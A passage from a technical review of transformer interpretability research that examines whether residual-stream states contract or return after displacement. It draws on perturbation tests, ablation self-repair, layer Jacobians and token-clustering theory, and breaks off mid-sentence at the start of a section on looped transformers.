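A hidden state may seem to sit in a basin if moving it barely changes the model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied this by moving gradually from one prompt's state to another's. Let A and B be the last-token states of two prompts after the first layer. They ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured the distance d(α) between the final hidden state and its value in the unmodified run.

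For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in", d(α) was nearly flat at first, jumped partway along, and was nearly flat again near B. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. Results were similar in several model families, but not in Gemma. The stable regions are therefore a product of training, whereas most of the evidence for contraction does not establish that training causes it.

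However, the plots show d(α)/d(1), the distance relative to where the full replacement ends up. To get the gain over all the remaining layers, one has to restore the scale:

gain = d(α) / (α · ‖B − A‖)

Suppose A and B are 1 apart after the first layer and the full replacement moves the final state by 100. At α = 0.2, a relative distance of 0.02 means the displacement has grown tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, even though it looks like a plateau. Contraction at this α would require a relative distance below 0.002. A scale factor this large is plausible because Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances between prompts grow greatly with depth.

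The jump is a further difficulty because the relative distance has to go from 0 to 1, so a flat stretch in one place requires a steep one elsewhere. If 80% of the change happens within a tenth of the way, displacements there grow eight times as much as the gap between the two endpoints. This resembles the classifier-like map, in which states near a boundary separate even though those on either side settle.

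For similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight in a small Qwen2 model. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both states lie in one stable region. But untrained models, which have no such regions, also give nearly straight curves, so the shape alone doesn't show that the states share a region. The absolute value of d(1) would be more informative. The experiment is also weak evidence about late layers, because it replaces the state after layer 1. A check at layer 7 of a 28-layer model gave a smoother jump, but neither test identifies which layers flatten the curve.

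Some plateaus come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B in extremely small steps at 32-bit precision. Rounding erased most steps, leaving the final state unchanged, but a few caused sudden jumps. A plateau at that scale is therefore not evidence that the layers corrected the displacement.

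Output measures also cannot show whether a harmless error was corrected. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduced computing faults into one block of a model at a time. On a set of science questions, the Phi model scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with a fault in any one of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with a fault in one of the last three. The paper calls this self-correction, but the early faults could equally have persisted in directions that did not affect the answer.

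*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly reports that later layers partly repair displacements in narrow subspaces related to prediction. It measured the change in the next-token distribution after intervening about an eighth of the way through the model. Randomising the state within one subspace of about four dimensions changed the distribution by 0.052 nats, and halving the state in thousands of other dimensions changed it by about as much, 0.047 nats. The second result can be explained without repair, because halving almost every coordinate hardly changes the state's direction, and the next layer's normalisation removes the change in length.

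### Random noise in ordinary and looped models

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured gain most directly, in *Beyond Depth Truncation*. They added random noise with 10% of the state's length partway through a model and tracked the noise's size over later steps. They compared two ordinary transformers with two looped ones: Sona, their own small model, which applies each of two blocks four times, and Huginn, which applies the same four-layer block up to 32 times. The last column below is calculated by assuming that the published ratio holds at every step.

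| Model | Steps | Noise ratio per step | Ratio compounded over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 layers | 1.011 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 layers | 1.060 | 5.1 |
| Sona | 8 block applications | 1.067 | 1.7 |
| Huginn | 32 block applications | 0.892 | 0.03 |

The noise grew in both ordinary transformers, so random displacements did not return. For Qwen3-1.7B, Dau and colleagues also report that the noise grew more than 80-fold across the 28 layers, far more than the 5.1-fold growth in the table. The 80-fold figure is the total gain, which is the final size of the noise divided by its initial size. The 5.1-fold figure comes from compounding 1.060, a typical gain for one step, over the 28 layers. Dau and colleagues don't say how they averaged the 1.060.

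The figure of 1.060 can't be the arithmetic mean of the layer gains in a single run with 80-fold growth, because 28 gains with that mean have a product of at most 5.1. It could be the median, since 26 layers with a gain of 1.060 and two with a gain of 4.2 would have a median of 1.060 and a product of about 80. A few texts with extreme growth could also have raised the total. The total matters more for whether a displaced state returns, because a few layers with large gains can outweigh many that change the noise very little.

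Neither figure measures the noise relative to the state at the same point in the network. Noise that starts at 10% of the state's length and grows 80-fold ends up 8 times as long as the original state. If the state itself grows 100-fold, the noise ends up at 8% of the state's length, slightly less than at the start. The state could grow that much, since some early updates in the ordinary transformers were 25 to 33 times as long as the state they were added to. The noise test is therefore evidence against contraction in absolute distance, but it does not show whether the displacement shrinks relative to the state.

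In Huginn, by contrast, random displacements fade. If each pass reduces the noise to 89.2% of its size, about 16% remains after 16 passes and 3% after 32. Huginn's states also appear to settle, since its updates shrank from 92% of the state's length to 1.9%, and stopping after 16 passes instead of 32 raised the loss by only 0.0018 nats. Dau and colleagues call Huginn a contraction mapping, but testing noise of one size in random directions can't establish that every pair of states gets closer.

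They found that a short run of 1,000 more training steps with a varying number of passes did not make Sona, a looped model, contract. They ran this test because they first suspected that such training was why Huginn contracts. Sona's noise ratio was 1.053 afterwards, compared with 1.069 after the same amount of training at fixed depth. Looping alone does not cause contraction either, since Sona amplifies noise as well.

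Averaging over layers could hide contraction in the last layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed tiny random displacements of one token's embedding through a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. The displacements grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The pattern was qualitatively the same in Phi-4-mini.

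Among these experiments, this is the clearest sign of late contraction in an ordinary transformer, but the shrinking is relative to a plateau in the middle layers that follows a large initial increase. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model is committing to a next token, in which case the effect would result from what the output layer requires. The same effect would appear if all state vectors got shorter in the last layers, even if the angles between them stayed the same.

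Within the middle plateau, the displacement was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. Basins would be expected to have a threshold beyond which displaced states stop returning, but these displacements were probably too small to reach one.

### Random, data-aligned and adversarial displacements

These experiments disagree partly because they displace states in different directions. Random noise spreads over thousands of dimensions, so a few strongly amplified directions have little effect on its total size. If the model multiplies displacements by 10 along one direction out of 4,096 and by 0.5 along all the others, a typical random displacement shrinks to about 52% of its original size.

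A data-aligned displacement, such as a concept vector or a step from one prompt's state A toward another prompt's state B, moves the state in a direction that carries meaning. Full return would often be a fault in this case. Once a state has moved all the way to B, only the context at earlier positions lets the later layers distinguish it from a state that B's prompt produced. If those layers always brought it back to A, they would also erase legitimate differences between prompts. It is therefore more useful to measure how far a state can move toward B before it stops returning, and a complete answer requires absolute distances at every layer.

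Islam and colleagues came closest to testing adversarial displacements, which are chosen to have the largest possible effect. They compared the input directions that Llama 3.1 8B stretches most and least. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the calculated gains from input to final state ranged from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 615. Displacements of size 0.1 grew broadly as expected, with the most growth in the most sensitive directions. At size 10⁻¹⁰, rounding errors dominated and displacements grew by similar amounts in all directions. These displacements start at the input, so they do not identify the worst case for late layers. None of the recovery experiments searched for late-layer displacements that would fail to return.

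### Self-repair after a component is removed

Removing, or ablating, part of a model, such as one attention head, also displaces the hidden state, and the displacement is the missing output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. It also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the most likely token. Such a layer can compensate by reducing that score less when the signal for the token is weaker.

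Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was incomplete on average, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

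Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. It divides the state by a factor S proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller. If no later component responds, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so self-repair is 0.29. More than half of the loss has been made up, although no later layer has moved the state back. The shorter state simply gets magnified more.

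Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the share at no more than 4.5% in the cases they audited. They studied the gap between the logits for "true" and "false" in four instruction-tuned models. This gap is often smaller than a single large logit, so rescaling has less to magnify. The two estimates therefore don't necessarily conflict.

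Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation for the rest. They varied the signal from one or two important neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution E of a later neuron or similar unit followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A unit with a negative γ counteracts the signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which can look like a new response to the removal. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

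Contraction requires this kind of response, one that opposes a change in proportion to its size. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. The correction was also partial, since switching the important neurons to the opposite signal still removed 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the answer.

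Some repair is much more complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between two names, such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three heads that mainly supply "Mary" reduced its lead over "John", initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. The paper ranks heads by how much more they matter after the removal. This ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, and freezing normalisation did not remove the signal.

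They then removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth, drop in task performance and size of the output change. The AUROC for the same eight backup heads fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backup heads evidently respond to the loss of a particular signal, which fits a learned circuit better than a general pull on any displaced state. Other heads may compensate for the other removals. Even so, the restored lead is only a difference between two logits, and a hidden state far from its original path can produce the same difference.

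## Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents of trained layers

A perturbation experiment gives the gain only for the displacements that the experimenter tried. A layer's Jacobian gives it for every direction at once, as long as the displacement is very small, so it is the most direct test of the contraction claim. For a layer that turns h into h + f(h), the Jacobian is

J = I + R

Here I is the identity matrix, which comes from the residual connection, and R contains the derivatives of the update f. A tiny displacement δ before the layer becomes Jδ after it.

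The layer contracts small differences around a state if its Jacobian J shortens displacements in every direction, and contracting a whole region requires this at every state in it. Because the residual connection passes every displacement on unchanged, the update has to oppose displacements in every direction of the state space, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. This means v·Rv has to be negative for every direction v, where R is the Jacobian of the update.

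### Singular values, eigenvalues and effective rank

Every Jacobian maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which it stretches them. Since σ₁ is the largest stretch in any direction, the contraction claim requires σ₁ to be below 1. The stretch in a random direction is typically close to the root mean square of all the singular values. Jaca and colleagues compute both σ₁ and the average stretch over random directions, which can differ greatly.

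An eigenvector is a direction that J rescales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which J rotates and scales displacements. Eigenvalues determine the long-run behavior when the same matrix acts repeatedly. In an ordinary transformer, each Jacobian acts only once per pass, so eigenvalues are a less direct guide. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, J stretches some direction, but J can also stretch a direction when all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

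Effective rank is a measure of how many directions carry most of the gain:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

Effective rank measures how evenly a map's gain is spread across directions, not whether any gain is below 1. If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. Multiplying every singular value by 100 or by 0.01 doesn't change it.

### Growth when every eigenvalue is below one

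A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, as symmetric matrices do. Its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so it shrinks every displacement if those values are all below 1. A non-normal matrix can stretch some displacements even when all its eigenvalues are small.

The map (x, y) → (0.8x + 2y, 0.6y) has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.6, so applying it repeatedly shrinks every displacement toward zero. But the displacement (0, 1) first grows, becoming (2, 0.6), then (2.8, 0.36), then (2.96, 0.22). Its length rises from 1 to 2.97 in three steps and only drops below 1 at the eleventh. If each layer of a 12-layer network applied this map, the displacement would be longer than at the start through the first ten layers.

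The growth happens because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−10, 1), lie almost along the same line. The displacement (0, 1) is the sum of (10, 0) and (−10, 1), two long vectors that nearly cancel. Each step shrinks the first to 80% of its length and the second to 60%, so they no longer nearly cancel and their sum is larger.

When the layers differ, the growth can continue indefinitely. For example, the maps (x, y) → (2y, 0) and (x, y) → (0, 2x) have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice sends every displacement to zero. But applying them alternately takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling its length at every layer.

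### Exact Jacobians of three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, evaluated at the last-token states of 1,000 WikiText passages. For OLMo, they did this at three training checkpoints, including the random initial weights, which provide an untrained baseline with the same architecture.

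An expanding mode is an eigenvalue with an absolute value above 1. In Llama, the share of expanding modes is lowest in layers 5 to 19, at 17% to 30%, and rises again in layers 20 to 31. If this share were a good measure of contraction, Llama would contract most in its middle layers and less in its late ones, contrary to what reports of late attractors would predict. An appendix gives a range of 33% to 61% for the expanding share, without explaining the discrepancy.

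The middle layers are also strongly non-normal, so their small eigenvalues are weak evidence of contraction. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it averages 0.30 in the middle layers and 0.56 in the late ones. Eigenvalues are therefore a better guide to one-step gains in the late layers than in the middle ones, and more of the late layers' eigenvalues exceed 1.

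The late layers are more symmetric because of the identity matrix. The size of R relative to J falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the residual connection, which passes a displacement on unchanged, contributes more to the output in late layers. The overlap for R alone stays below about 0.20 at every layer. In untrained OLMo the late layers are even more symmetric, at 0.98, compared with 0.86 after training.

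Late layers strongly shrink some directions. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, rises from 10²–10³ in Llama's middle layers to 10⁵–10⁶ in its late layers. The largest singular value changes comparatively little, so the increase comes mainly from a drop in the smallest. Each late layer must therefore nearly erase at least one direction, but the condition number doesn't show how many directions shrink this much.

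About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which Fernando and Guitchounts take as a sign that trained models route information through rotations. However, a random Gaussian matrix of the same size would have about 99%, so the percentage alone is not evidence of learned structure.

#### One token and an average matrix

Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian by passing the last-token state through an isolated copy of the layer, with no other tokens present. Displacing only the last position is reasonable, but removing the context is a bigger change. A lone token attends only to itself, whatever its state. In a real prompt, it may attend mostly to other tokens, and displacing its state can change its attention weights. The isolated Jacobian omits this effect and probably exaggerates the response that passes through the token's attention to itself.

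The eigenvalues also come from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians at each layer, which can be contractive even when the individual Jacobians are not. For example, rotations by 60° and −60° both preserve every length, but their average halves every vector. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared average and individual Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open models and found that their singular values can differ markedly. They also show that averaging favours directions that respond the same way in every context, because responses specific to one context tend to cancel.

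This bias weakens the evidence for contraction more than the evidence against it. The largest singular value of an average matrix is never greater than the average of the individual matrices' largest singular values, so if the average Jacobian has an eigenvalue above 1, some of the individual Jacobians must stretch a direction. The expanding modes that Fernando and Guitchounts found at every depth therefore rule out strict contraction, at least for isolated tokens. But averaging could partly explain why 70% to 83% of modes shrink in Llama's middle layers.

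Their threshold of 1 is also not adjusted for growth in the hidden state's norm, so a mode can count as expanding even when it shrinks relative to the state.

### How training changes the largest stretch

Farid corrects for norm growth. For each layer of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, he found the largest singular value σ of the Jacobian and calculated a relative exponent:

log σ − log(‖x(l+1)‖ / ‖x(l)‖)

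Here x(l) is the whole residual stream of a 16-token context, so these Jacobians include the effects of attention between tokens. A displacement that grows as fast as the norm of the stream has a relative exponent of zero. A layer contracts displacements relative to that norm only if its relative exponent is negative.

| Quantity | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
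|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence between layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the trained models, the most sensitive direction in a typical layer grows about nine or ten times as much as the residual stream does, compared with about twice as much before training. The increase is not steady. At step 128 of training, the exponent of Pythia-70M's last layer fell from 0.53 to 0.22. A positive exponent means stretching, so this drop is weaker stretching rather than the further contraction Farid describes.

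These results are strong evidence against strict contraction, at least for the two small models and eight prompts tested. Most directions could still shrink, because σ describes only the most stretched direction. The correction for norm growth uses the combined norm of all 16 tokens. A massive activation at the first token could dominate that norm, so the correction may be wrong for the other tokens.

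### Why successive stretches do not multiply

If each layer's most stretched output were the next layer's most sensitive input, the largest stretch of the whole stack would equal the product of the layers' largest stretches. It is much smaller. Farid's coherence ratio is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. For example, suppose two layers can each stretch some direction tenfold, but the second doesn't change the length of the first one's stretched output. The total stretch is then 10 instead of 100, and the coherence is 0.5. In the trained models, the coherence is 0.36 and 0.22.

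Over the 12 layers of trained Pythia-160M, an exponent of 0.58 per layer gives a total stretch of e^6.96, or about 1,000. This includes norm growth, because Farid corrected only the exponents of individual layers. We can roughly estimate the correction from his published values. The layers' uncorrected exponents average 0.58 / 0.22 = 2.64 and their relative exponents average 2.17, so norm growth accounts for about 0.47 per layer. Subtracting this from 0.58 leaves 0.11 per layer, or a total stretch of about four relative to the state, though rounding in the published values allows anything from about 1.4 to about 10. The same calculation gives roughly nine for Pythia-70M.

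The most stretched direction still grows relative to the state, but by much less than one would expect from the individual layers. The corresponding estimates for the untrained models are about seven for Pythia-70M and eight for Pythia-160M, so these figures do not clearly show that training made the whole stack more expansive in relative terms.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found little alignment between successive layers in larger models. They compared the 64 output directions that one layer stretches most with the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. The mean overlap was 0.016 in Llama, the same as for random directions, and 0.032 in trained OLMo.

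An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30 language models and found that the leading singular directions of different layers align, which they call coupling. Untrained models showed no coupling across depth, but it grew during training and was stronger in models with higher benchmark scores.

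The two studies compare different pairs of directions. Aubry and colleagues' main measure of coupling is high when two layers respond to the same input directions and write to the same output directions. For gains to multiply, one layer's output directions have to match the next layer's input directions. For example, if every update copies the displacement along direction a into a perpendicular direction b, the layers are perfectly coupled, but each layer adds the same amount, so a displacement of length 1 along a grows only to about 10 after ten layers. If the layers instead copied a into a, the displacement would double at each layer and reach 1,024.

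Aubry and colleagues left out the residual connection, so the overlap for R alone is a fairer comparison. It is 0.019 in Llama and 0.060 in trained OLMo, where it reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in some middle layers. They also kept the rest of the prompt in place, which could explain some of the remaining difference. Because their Jacobians leave out the identity, the singular values don't directly show whether a layer contracts. If a displacement changes the update by 0.3 times the displacement's length, the whole layer could have a gain anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, depending on the direction of that change.

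### Funnelling without contraction

To follow a displacement from layer l to the output, one multiplies the Jacobians of all the layers it passes through. In Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the effective rank of this product falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the full stack, which they describe as about seven surviving directions out of 4,096. In Gemma, the full-stack value is 5.9.

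A fall in effective rank does not show that the weaker directions shrink. If two directions have gains of 1.5 and 0.9 per layer, their gains over ten layers are 57.7 and 0.35, and the effective rank falls from 1.78 to almost exactly 1. If the gains per layer are 1.5 and 1.1, they become 57.7 and 2.6 over ten layers, and the effective rank still falls, from 1.91 to 1.01. The product aligns most displacements with the stronger direction in both cases, but it contracts the weaker direction only in the first.

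Contraction in most directions doesn't bring displaced states to a single point. Even if displacements along 4,089 of Llama's directions vanished completely, small displacements along the other seven would leave the final states spread over a seven-dimensional region. A displaced state would return to its path only if its displacement lay entirely within the 4,089 contracting directions.

When layers expand only a few directions and contract the rest, most random displacements lie mainly in the contracting directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement typically has a component of only about 4% of its length (the square root of 7/4,096) in any given seven-dimensional subspace. Suppose that seven directions have a gain of 1.5 per layer and all others have a gain of 0.9. After five layers, a random displacement has shrunk to 67% of its original length, while one along the seven expanding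 directions has grown to 7.6 times its original length. After ten layers, the random displacement has grown to 2.4 times its original length and the other to 57.7 times. An experiment that adds random noise and follows it for only a few late layers could therefore find contraction in a model that amplifies displacements along particular directions.

Islam and colleagues calculated a very wide range of gains for a single prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that a real model erases some displacements and amplifies others. However, Fernando and Guitchounts found that effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, so this narrowing does not come mainly from the late ones.

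#### How much of the funnel is learned

The effective rank of OLMo's full stack falls from about 326 at initialisation to about 42 after training, a factor of about eight. Fernando and Guitchounts call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the difference is that large only if one compares the trained stack with a single untrained layer, which has an effective rank of about 4,006.

The effective ranks of single layers and full stacks are not always comparable. For Llama and for OLMo's composed maps, the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the effective rank could not exceed 512. Llama's 436 for the last layer and untrained OLMo's 326 are therefore probably too low. The same limit applied to both the trained and untrained OLMo stacks, and comparing them still shows a clear effect of training.

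A few directions can also come to dominate in random layers that have learned nothing. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, studied products of random weight matrices and random masks that set some coordinates to zero. They prove that the leading singular values of such a product grow or shrink at different exponential rates, so the ratios between them increase exponentially with depth. Their model has no residual connections, which would keep an untrained layer closer to the identity and slow this separation.

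The effect is weaker in wide networks. A product of 32 random Gaussian matrices of width 4,096 should still have an effective rank of at least about 124. Random multiplication alone therefore leaves a much higher effective rank than trained Llama has.

Fernando and Guitchounts attributed much of the funnel to non-normality. Any matrix is triangular in a suitable set of perpendicular coordinates, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and its non-normal part above the diagonal. In the map (0.8x + 2y, 0.6y), for example, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.6, and the coefficient 2 is the non-normal part. They scaled the non-normal part of every layer's average Jacobian, kept the eigenvalues fixed and recalculated the effective rank of the full stack.

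| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part widened the funnel about sixfold in each model. Replacing it with a random matrix of the same overall size gave effective ranks of 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so its learned structure matters, not just its size. Adding it back also increased the overall size of the composed map by several orders of magnitude. The non-normal part therefore narrows the funnel but also amplifies displacements, whereas a contraction would shrink them.

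The values for the trained models are 7.1 in Llama and 55.5 in OLMo, compared with 6.7 and 42 earlier. They are close enough to suggest that the earlier products also used average Jacobians, though Fernando and Guitchounts don't specify this. If so, those products may miss sensitive directions that vary from prompt to prompt.

#### A linear map that is exact at one point

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a similar narrowing, which Fernando and Guitchounts cite as strong evidence for the funnel. Golden's method freezes the nonlinear parts of a model, such as the attention weights and the normalisation factors, at the values they take for one prompt. This leaves a linear map, the detached Jacobian, that reproduces the model's final state for that prompt almost exactly. Golden measured the map's stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided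 by the largest of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with the layer's depth.

However, the detached Jacobian does not describe how the model responds to a displacement. Take the Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), at x = 2. Freezing the sigmoid gives a linear factor of 0.88, which reproduces the output exactly. But moving x also changes the sigmoid, so the true derivative is 1.09. A small displacement therefore grows, although the frozen map would shrink it. As Golden notes, the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input where it was computed. Its falling rank shows that a few directions account for most of the linear map that produces the output, but it isn't independent evidence that displacements narrow to the same few directions.

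### Stretching at class boundaries

Results from small classifiers suggest that whether a network stretches or contracts depends on where the state is. When Storm and colleagues made their narrow networks deeper, the largest singular value on the ridges along the class boundary levelled off, while the second largest fell exponentially and was below 1. The network therefore stretched displacements across the boundary and shrank those along it. These networks have no residual connections, so a displacement can shrink without an update that opposes it.

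Training also centred the distribution of the largest exponents on zero, whether most were negative or positive at initialisation. Storm and colleagues attribute this to a combination of stretching near the boundary and contraction elsewhere. The average exponent can therefore be near zero even when a network stretches some regions and contracts others.

Along a ridge in the largest exponent, displacements in other directions can grow or shrink. In one example in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, the smaller exponent was also positive along the boundary, so displacements grew in every direction, while in another example it was negative. Panahi and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, the stretching from input to output probability can even have a local minimum at a boundary. They also distinguish the total stretching of a hidden state from the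 part that affects the output layer's prediction, since a displacement may grow a lot without changing that prediction.

In a language model, the comparable boundaries separate states with different top tokens. Neither Farid nor Fernando and Guitchounts sorted their Jacobians by distance from such a boundary. Their averages could therefore mix states with confident predictions, where late layers contract more, and states near a boundary, where late layers stretch.

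## Where contraction is established: idealised attention and looped transformers

Two systems simpler than an ordinary transformer allow firmer conclusions about contraction. One is an idealised form of attention, for which mathematicians have proved that tokens move closer together. The other is the looped transformer, which reuses one block of layers, so researchers can keep applying it and see whether the hidden states settle.

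### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet model the tokens of one prompt as particles on a sphere of radius 1. The sphere stands in for normalisation. As Farid writes the model, token i moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i [ (1/Z_i) · Σ_j exp(β ⟨Q x_i, K x_j⟩) · V x_j ]

Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and β controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best-matching tokens. Z_i makes the weights sum to one, and P_i removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. The model uses the same matrices at all times and has no feed-forward step, and every token attends to every other.

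Geshkovski and colleagues proved that tokens form clusters over time for a broad range of query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V). In the simplest cases, all the tokens converge to a single point. If Q, K and V are identity matrices, each token moves toward a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on tokens that already point in a similar direction.

They also proved, in 2024, that several clusters can survive for an exponentially long time before they merge. Two tokens are enough to see why. With identity matrices, the angle θ between them shrinks at the rate

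2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ)))

At β = 10, tokens 10° apart approach each other at about 9° per unit of time, but tokens 90° apart approach at only 0.005° per unit. Nearby tokens merge within a few units, while a pair at right angles takes about 1,100 units. At β = 20, that pair takes about 12 million units. Physicists call such long-lived arrangements metastable. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a transformer runs out of layers long before the last merger, so Farid places real models in this transient phase.

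These results concern tokens within one prompt, whereas the convergence claim is about different prompts that share a meaning or an output. Suppose the tokens lie on a circle, the matrices are identity matrices, and a second prompt is a copy of the first with every token rotated by 30°. The forces between tokens depend only on their relative angles, so the second prompt remains a rotated copy of the first. Each prompt's tokens collapse to a point, and the two points stay 30° apart.

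The claim that a perturbed state returns to where it would have been is also only partly true. If ten tokens sit close together and you move one by 10°, it rejoins the group, but the group ends up about 1° away from where it would have been.

Dong and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that in stacks of pure attention, with no residual connections or feed-forward steps, the states of all tokens approach a common state doubly exponentially with depth. For example, a difference between token states might shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001 in three layers. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix of identical token states has rank one. Complete transformer blocks resist it. The residual connection adds each token's own state to the attention output, and Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, describes the feed-forward step as the part that prevents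 the collapse.

### Token clusters in trained models

Farid checked the prediction in GPT-2 on 20 prompts. He scaled every token's state to length one, averaged these vectors over the prompt and measured the length of the average. This length is 1 if all tokens point the same way and 1/√n if n tokens are mutually perpendicular. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, much as the idealised model predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

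The trained embeddings already share a direction, so the high values in GPT-2 are mostly anisotropy present before the first layer. The values could still have risen toward 1, but they did not. Attention does tend to average tokens together, and this effect is stronger in the untrained baseline, but the trained layers seem to offset it.

However, Farid's average cannot detect separate clusters. Two equal, tight clusters at right angles give 0.71, and tightening them further does not raise it. *Part 1*, the first in a series of LessWrong posts, looked for clusters directly in the four GPT-2 sizes, BERT-base and two versions of ALBERT, a model that applies one layer repeatedly. The prompts included English prose, source code and LaTeX. One measure, the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, increased with depth in every model and reached 0.87 to 0.97 in GPT-2 Small on long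 prompts. Groups of tokens also persisted over runs of layers before reorganising, which *Part 1* presents as confirmation of metastability.

A growing common vector could produce much of this even without clusters. The persistence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the post identifies a plateau partly by high similarity between the geometry of consecutive layers, and any run of small relative updates in a residual stream produces that similarity.

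The two measurements of GPT-2 are also hard to reconcile. If 97% of pairs have a cosine above 0.9, Farid's average must be at least 0.91, higher than any value he reports for the trained model. He measured the states entering each layer, which leaves out the last layer's output, and his prompts may have been shorter. The post found no clustering in an untrained ALBERT-base, while tokens in Farid's untrained GPT-2 clearly moved closer together. The models and measures differ, so it isn't clear whether training creates the clusters or only changes their number and tightness.

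Two of the theory's more specific predictions failed. In the idealised model, an "interaction energy", the sum of exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) over all pairs of tokens, can only increase. In the trained models it fell at some layer for every model, prompt and value of β tested, so some layers must push tokens apart. A learned value matrix can do this by reversing the direction of the pull. The theory also predicts faster collapse in higher dimensions, but ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, collapsed more slowly than ALBERT-base, with 768. After 48 passes, fewer than 30% of ALBERT-xlarge's token pairs exceeded 0.9. Nearly all did in ALBERT-base, but the runs lasted up to about 60 passes, and ALBERT-base normally uses 12.

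### Fixed points in looped transformers

Because a looped model applies the same map F at every pass, it can have a fixed point in the strict sense. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) writes one pass as

z(r+1) = F(z(r); x)

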